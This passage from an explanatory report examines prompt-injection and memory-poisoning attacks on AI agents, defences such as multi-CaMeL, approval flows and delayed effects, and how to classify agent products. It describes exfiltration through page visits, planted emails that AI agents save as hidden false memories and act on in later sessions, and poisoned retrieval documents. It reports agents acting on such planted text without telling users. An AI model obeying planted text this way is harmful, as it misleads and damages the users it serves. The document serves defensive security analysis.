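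Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one input for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, so the sending agent must pass the summary as data, which the receiving agent's privileged model never sees.

They compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, with 949 attacked runs for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points compared with separate CaMeL agents, or by 0.85 points with the two strongest models.

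The averages combine very different results across models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to zero, but attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and doesn't mean the model would resist adaptive ones. The same caution applies to multi-CaMeL's measured rate. The case for multi-CaMeL depends less on that rate than on the argument that planted text cannot get into an agent's instructions.

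### Approval, delay and undo

Some decisions still need a person. If an agent is about to email a new address, no rule can establish whether the user wants to write to it. An approval box should show the actual recipient and amount from the tool call rather than the model's description of them, which planted text may have influenced.

Approval works poorly when the agent asks too often. In sessions with hundreds of actions, users get used to clicking through prompts, a problem Anthropic calls consent fatigue. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, the user will approve harmless requests for more than six months, on average, before seeing a malicious one. Willison adds that even careful people make mistakes, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

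Anthropic suggests that users focus on a plan of the whole task and still approve individual actions where that is useful. Its coding agent has a mode that only reads files and asks questions until the user has seen the plan. This works only if the plan is short enough to read. A plan made before the agent reads an email also can't show what text planted in that email will lead the agent to propose.

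Software can check a plan more thoroughly than a person can. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts a CaMeL program into a map of every path it could take, then tests the map against rules. A rule might forbid sending money to a recipient whose details came from untrusted text. If any path breaks a rule, the system rejects the plan before any tool runs and returns it to the model for repair. The map simplifies loops, so the system may also reject some safe plans.

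Defenders can save approvals for actions that are hard to reverse. The table suggests controls for the mailbox agent.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Move a newsletter to the trash | Yes | Keep a log and offer an undo button |
| Accept a new meeting time | Only by sending a correction | Hold the email for a few minutes |
| Pay a supplier | Depends on the supplier or the bank | Pay stored accounts only, with approval above a limit |
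| Send bank statements to an outside address | No | Block it unless the user chose the recipient |

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It works well for files, as long as the agent can't delete the backups too. In CAISI's ransom test, a backup would restore the deleted files, but the stranger would still have copies and could threaten to publish them.

A system can also delay an action's outside effects until they pass a check, so nothing has to be recalled if the check fails. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that holds these effects back but lets the agent keep working. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, it cut the attack success rate to 1.7%, compared with 37.8% for an undefended agent. With no attack under way, it completed 51.7% of tasks, compared with 53.3% for the undefended agent. Under attack, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended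 agent. The delay causes more problems as the agent works further ahead of the held effects, since later steps may depend on an email that hasn't gone out.

### Will better models be enough?

The case for relying on better models is that the attack success rate may become low enough to accept, as banks accept some card fraud. The 2026 results partly support this. OpenAI reported in July that its latest models had almost perfect scores on common tests, and three months later Peters-Gill and colleagues reported an attack success rate of zero for GPT-5.5. A better model also protects an agent in situations that no rule covers, while leaving it free to do useful work. Anthropic told CAISI in March that developers should build agents that recognise and manage risk themselves "rather than depending entirely on human review of each step".

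But Anthropic doesn't think this will be enough. "No model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs," it wrote in the same document, adding that security designs relying on perfect model behaviour will eventually fail. Garby and colleagues argue that every detector that inspects text for attacks invites a new way around it "and guarantees nothing". Willison considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks a failure by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

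The two sides partly disagree about which number matters. Multiplying the number of attacks an agent reads in a day ($N \times q$) by the chance that each succeeds ($p$) and the cost of a success ($L$) gives the expected daily loss:

$$N \times q \times p \times L.$$

Defenders can lower $p$ with better models and $L$ with limits outside the model. In the earlier example, attackers hijacked about 500 agents a day among a million users. If each hijacking sent $900 to a stranger, the users would lose $450,000 a day. A model ten times as resistant would cut that to $45,000, provided attackers didn't adapt. A rule that allows payments only to stored accounts would prevent all these payments, however often the model failed, as long as planted text couldn't get the agent to add an account.

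A guarantee of this kind covers only what the rule describes. Limits on payments do not prevent a misleading summary, so the user still depends on the model to summarize accurately. A low failure rate may be good enough when the user can easily undo a mistake, such as a newsletter moved to the trash. But a low average rate is weak protection for a large payment or a confidential file, because an attacker can keep trying. In those cases, a limit outside the model is worth some lost convenience.

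## Which systems are hard to place on either side of the line?

CAISI limited its January request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. Four kinds of product are hard to classify on that basis: tools that only fetch web pages, systems that keep notes between sessions, advice tools whose users carry out the advice, and retrieval tools that pass their results to an agent.

### Tools that only fetch web pages

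A request to read a web page can also send data out, as it did in EchoLeak. A web address can include extra text after the site's name, such as a search query. An attacker can plant text that leads a model to put private information there, such as the title of a confidential document, and then read it in the log of the server that receives the request.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites doesn't solve this. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's server. A strict list also causes frequent false alarms, and people learn to click through the warnings.

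OpenAI checks the exact address instead. It runs a crawler, a program that records public web pages and has no access to users' conversations. If the crawler has already recorded an address, that address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, and ChatGPT can fetch the page automatically. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user gets a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI says the same check covers searches in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. It claims only that the check prevents information from leaking unnoticed through the address itself. The page may still contain false claims or planted instructions.

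An agent can also leak data without putting private text in any one address. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes a local test in which a site posing as a coffee shop got an agent to spell out remembered personal data through a series of page visits. The data ended up in the server's log, while the user got a harmless summary of the site. If a site has $k$ pages, each visit can convey up to $\log_2 k$ bits of information, so $n$ visits can convey

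$$n \log_2 k \text{ bits}.$$

A system can leak a ten-digit phone number in ten visits to a site with ten pages, one for each digit. If OpenAI's crawler had already recorded all ten pages, each visit would pass a check that looked at one address at a time.

A tool that only fetches web pages is better left outside the agent category, though there is a fair argument that it acts on the world. The log entry it leaves is outside the system, lasts, and is useful to an attacker, so it is more than routine record-keeping. But every web request leaves a log entry, so counting them would bring nearly every online product into the category. A company can also test a product for leaks without calling it an agent.

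The exception is a tool that can open any web address. Some links take effect as soon as anyone opens them, such as those that confirm a new email address or cancel a subscription. If a system can read the user's mail and open the links in it, planted text could get it to change the user's accounts, so the system belongs in the category. OpenAI's rule would block most such links from opening automatically, because a confirmation link is unique to its recipient and a public crawler shouldn't have recorded it.

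### Systems that remember

In July 2026, The Next Web reported on an agent that saved an attacker's emailed instructions to its long-term notes. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month, traces this kind of attack from the email to its later effects. In the paper's tests, the attacker sends one email, gets no feedback from the agent and doesn't know which model it uses. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves a false memory, doesn't tell the user, and behaves differently because of it in a later session, when the email is no longer in the context.

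Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 cases involving false facts or preferences about matters such as health, money and computer security. They put each false memory directly into the notes of an agent running GPT-5.4 and kept the 108 cases in which it changed the agent's behaviour as intended. They used 52 of these to train a small model against an imitation agent to write the emails, then tested it on the other 56.

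The table gives the share of test cases in which the whole attack succeeded. In background mode, the agent checks the mail on a schedule and contacts the user only when something meets a set condition.

| Model | Background mode | User asks the agent to check the mail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
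| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

MiniMax saved the false memory in 98.2% of those cases but usually revealed the attack in its long replies, so its 21.4% doesn't mean it resisted the attack. Zhang and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to notice as agents learn to work without commentary.

These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. Zhang and colleagues had already discarded the false memories that didn't affect GPT-5.4, and their tests began with the email already in the inbox, past any spam filter, though the emails in The Next Web's account did get past ordinary filters. Five simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so the attacker needed the trained model or something like it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

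Asking the agent to report what it has checked and done is a defence that takes almost no effort. When the user's request included this instruction, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. Most of the fall came from replies that exposed the attack. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to notice the report and delete the note. If the agent runs in the background, nobody may be reading its reports.

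A planted note can affect an agent for many sessions. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one text in an agent's first task and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. They tested five memory systems, with text tuned to each, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 9% to 46% of the later tasks, depending on the system. In a harder test, with several kinds of task and about 50 harmless conversations already in memory, the highest rate was 5.3%, but with one memory system the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the series. An agent that acted on the planted note sometimes recorded what it had done, which created another note with the same effect, so deleting the original may not stop the attack.

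Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, give an example that shows why memory is hard to classify. An email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent saves the new address. Later the user asks the agent to write to the colleague, and the message goes to the attacker. If $m$ stands for the agent's notes and $s$ for the state of the outside world, the attack has two steps:

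$$(m, s) \;\rightarrow\; (m', s) \;\rightarrow\; (m', s').$$

Only the second step counts as an action on the world under CAISI's test, and it follows an honest request from the user. Torres and colleagues got false information into memory in about 98% of attempts, and that information later affected the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time.

Here, the definition is more likely to mislead testers than to misclassify the agent. CAISI's test is based on what the whole system can do, so an agent that can send email was in the category before anyone planted a note. But a tester who looks for outside changes only during the session in which the agent reads the email would record a failed attack. A test of an agent with memory therefore needs at least one later session.

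Chat assistants can have memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could get ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store made-up facts about their users. Microsoft (2026) found that people were already using "Summarize with AI" buttons to poison assistants' memories for promotion. Hayum and colleagues suggest in a footnote that connecting a chatbot to memory may be enough to make it an agent. Under the external-effect test it isn't enough, because the user of a chatbot with no other tools still decides whether to act on its advice. A poisoned memory may still do more harm than one bad answer, since the chatbot may recommend the wrong product for months.

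### People who carry out the advice

A developer may accept dozens of code suggestions a day, and a clerk may pay bills from a model's summary of the mail. Neither the coding tool nor the summarizer changes anything until a person acts. The same is true on a smaller scale of links that a model suggests. In OpenAI's example, clicking a suggested link to a car search reveals to the search company that the user lives in London.

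If a person accepts whatever the model proposes, the model is in effect choosing the action, and it seems odd to exclude the product from the agent category just because someone pressed a key to approve it. But the supplier can't know how carefully each customer reads the proposals. If the classification depended on attention, the same product could change from an advice tool to an agent when its user got busy.

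A company can at least measure whether its staff are making real decisions. Suppose it mixes some proposals it knows to be bad into the normal flow, with safeguards so that none takes effect. Let $r$ be the share of bad proposals the reviewer rejects, and $f$ the share of good ones. The difference

$$d = r - f$$

shows how far the reviewer's answer depends on the quality of the proposal. A reviewer who rejects 45 of 50 bad proposals and 5 of 50 good ones has a $d$ of 0.8. One who rejects two of each has a $d$ of zero, and the approval has stopped being a real decision.

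The developer and the clerk can fail this test for different reasons. The developer has the code on the screen and could find a flaw by reading more carefully, but the clerk can't notice a bill that the model left out of the summary without seeing the original post. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, warns that people may rely too heavily on AI systems even at the lowest level of autonomy.

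It makes more sense to classify these products by what they let the person see and refuse. A code assistant is outside the category if the developer sees each change and has to accept it before anything runs, but inside if it is set to accept and run changes automatically. A payment screen with the model's summary and a "pay" button should also count as inside if the clerk can't see the account number, because the clerk has no way to check the payment the software would make. A clerk who reads the summary and then types the payment into the bank's own website is using an advice tool. If that clerk's $d$ is close to zero, the company has a serious problem, but it needs to fix it by changing how the clerk works rather than by calling the tool an agent.

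### Retrieval tools that feed an agent

Suppose an airline has a bot that answers questions about its refund rules and a separate agent that pays refunds. The bot only searches and answers, so it is outside the category. Then the airline lets the refund agent query the bot. An attacker submits a support ticket containing a false rule, the bot indexes the ticket and repeats the rule to the agent, and the agent pays a refund it should have refused.

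The attacker never contacted the agent. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists product reviews and support tickets among the ordinary ways to get a document into a knowledge base, and notes that one such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. This example might not count as hijacking, even though the airline would lose the money, because CAISI's definition requires malicious instructions and the ticket contained only a false fact.

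A planted document can also contain instructions. In a case study in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), an agent answered everyday questions using the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company whose old emails researchers often use for tests. One planted email stated that it was the only reliable source and that the rest of the mail had been tampered with. Once a search retrieved that email, it could steer what the agent did next. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that use retrieval, adds that an agent may search many times during one task, and each search is another chance to pick up planted text.

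Planted text can also spread from agent to agent. Hayum and colleagues cite an experiment on a network of a million agents that talked in random pairs. An attack placed in one agent's memory reached every agent within 27 to 31 rounds. If each affected agent can pass the attack to at most one partner per round, the number affected can at most double each round, so reaching a million takes at least 20 rounds ($2^{20} \approx 1.05$ million). The attack therefore spread at close to the maximum speed. Hayum and colleagues note that real networks are less uniform.

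If the airline tests only its refund agent, it may miss the support ticket, which entered through a product outside the category. CAISI's wording covers part of this problem because it treats several sub-agents and the software connecting them as one system. CAISI also asked how developers manage an agent's interactions with web services and other agents. But the airline may have bought the bot and the agent from different suppliers, and each could describe its own product accurately without mentioning the danger.

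The airline therefore has to trace where the bot's answers go. If they can reach a model that makes tool calls without a person's approval, the airline should test the bot as part of the agent. Otherwise, the bot falls outside the category. Because text from any public web page might reach some agent, a sensible limit is to apply this rule only to components the operator has chosen to connect.

### Grading systems instead of drawing a line

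These cases suggest grading systems instead by how independently they act, what they have permission to do and whether anyone can undo their actions. Hayum and colleagues include all three among ten factors they recommend assessing for any agent.

Scales of autonomy are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces them back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It adopts the five levels from Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are named after the role left to the user:

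| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs approval |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

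The code assistant is at L1 if it writes only what the developer asks for, or L2 if it works out the changes with the developer. The mail agent in Zhang and colleagues' tests is at about L4 in background mode, but closer to L3 when the user starts the task and is available to answer questions.

CAISI's test puts the mail agent in the category whether it runs in the background or the user starts it, so the test doesn't capture an important difference in how often the user learns of an attack. GPT-5.4 saved the false memory at similar rates in both modes, in 96.4% of background cases and 94.6% of user-started ones. But none of its background runs revealed the attack to the user, compared with about 18% of user-started runs.

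Autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger. A research assistant that searches and reads for hours without contacting anyone could be at L5 and still be unable to change any files, while a banking tool that moves large sums at the user's command is at L1. The other two grades are needed to compare their danger. Adding the three grades together would be a mistake, because an agent without permission to change anything could still get a high total from its autonomy, even though it can't make a harmful change.

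Several scales are also in use, and their levels don't match. *Defining AI Agents* compares some of them. On Morris and colleagues' scale, level 3 means the AI is an equal collaborator, while on Feng and colleagues' scale it means the agent leads and the user is a consultant. A contract that allows agents "up to level 3" is ambiguous unless it names the scale.

A sharp line is easier to apply than a set of grades. A buyer can ask a supplier to list every tool that changes anything and say who approves each use, then check the list. A regulator can say which products a rule covers, and a tester knows when to include tasks such as making an unauthorised payment. Grades leave more to argue about. If a mail agent asks before large payments but not small ones, its supplier might call it L3 and a cautious customer might call it L4.

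A line puts a support bot that can refund $20 in the same category as an agent that controls a company's bank account. It can also encourage bad design. If human approval takes a product out of the category, a supplier can escape the rules by adding an approval box that nobody reads. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question for agents at L4.

In practice, a graded scheme also draws lines, and several of them, because any rule attached to a grade needs a cut-off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the standard levels of driving automation as a scale that already supports regulation, and calls for stricter governance at higher levels of autonomy. A company could use CAISI's test to decide which products to test for hijacking, and grades to decide how many attacks to try and which actions need approval. It would still have to test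 products on both sides of CAISI's line for leaks.

Any classification can go out of date when a product's tools change. The Next Web reports that PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and that 931 of them changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector went from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. A customer who had approved the connector because it couldn't delete anything would have had to check it again.
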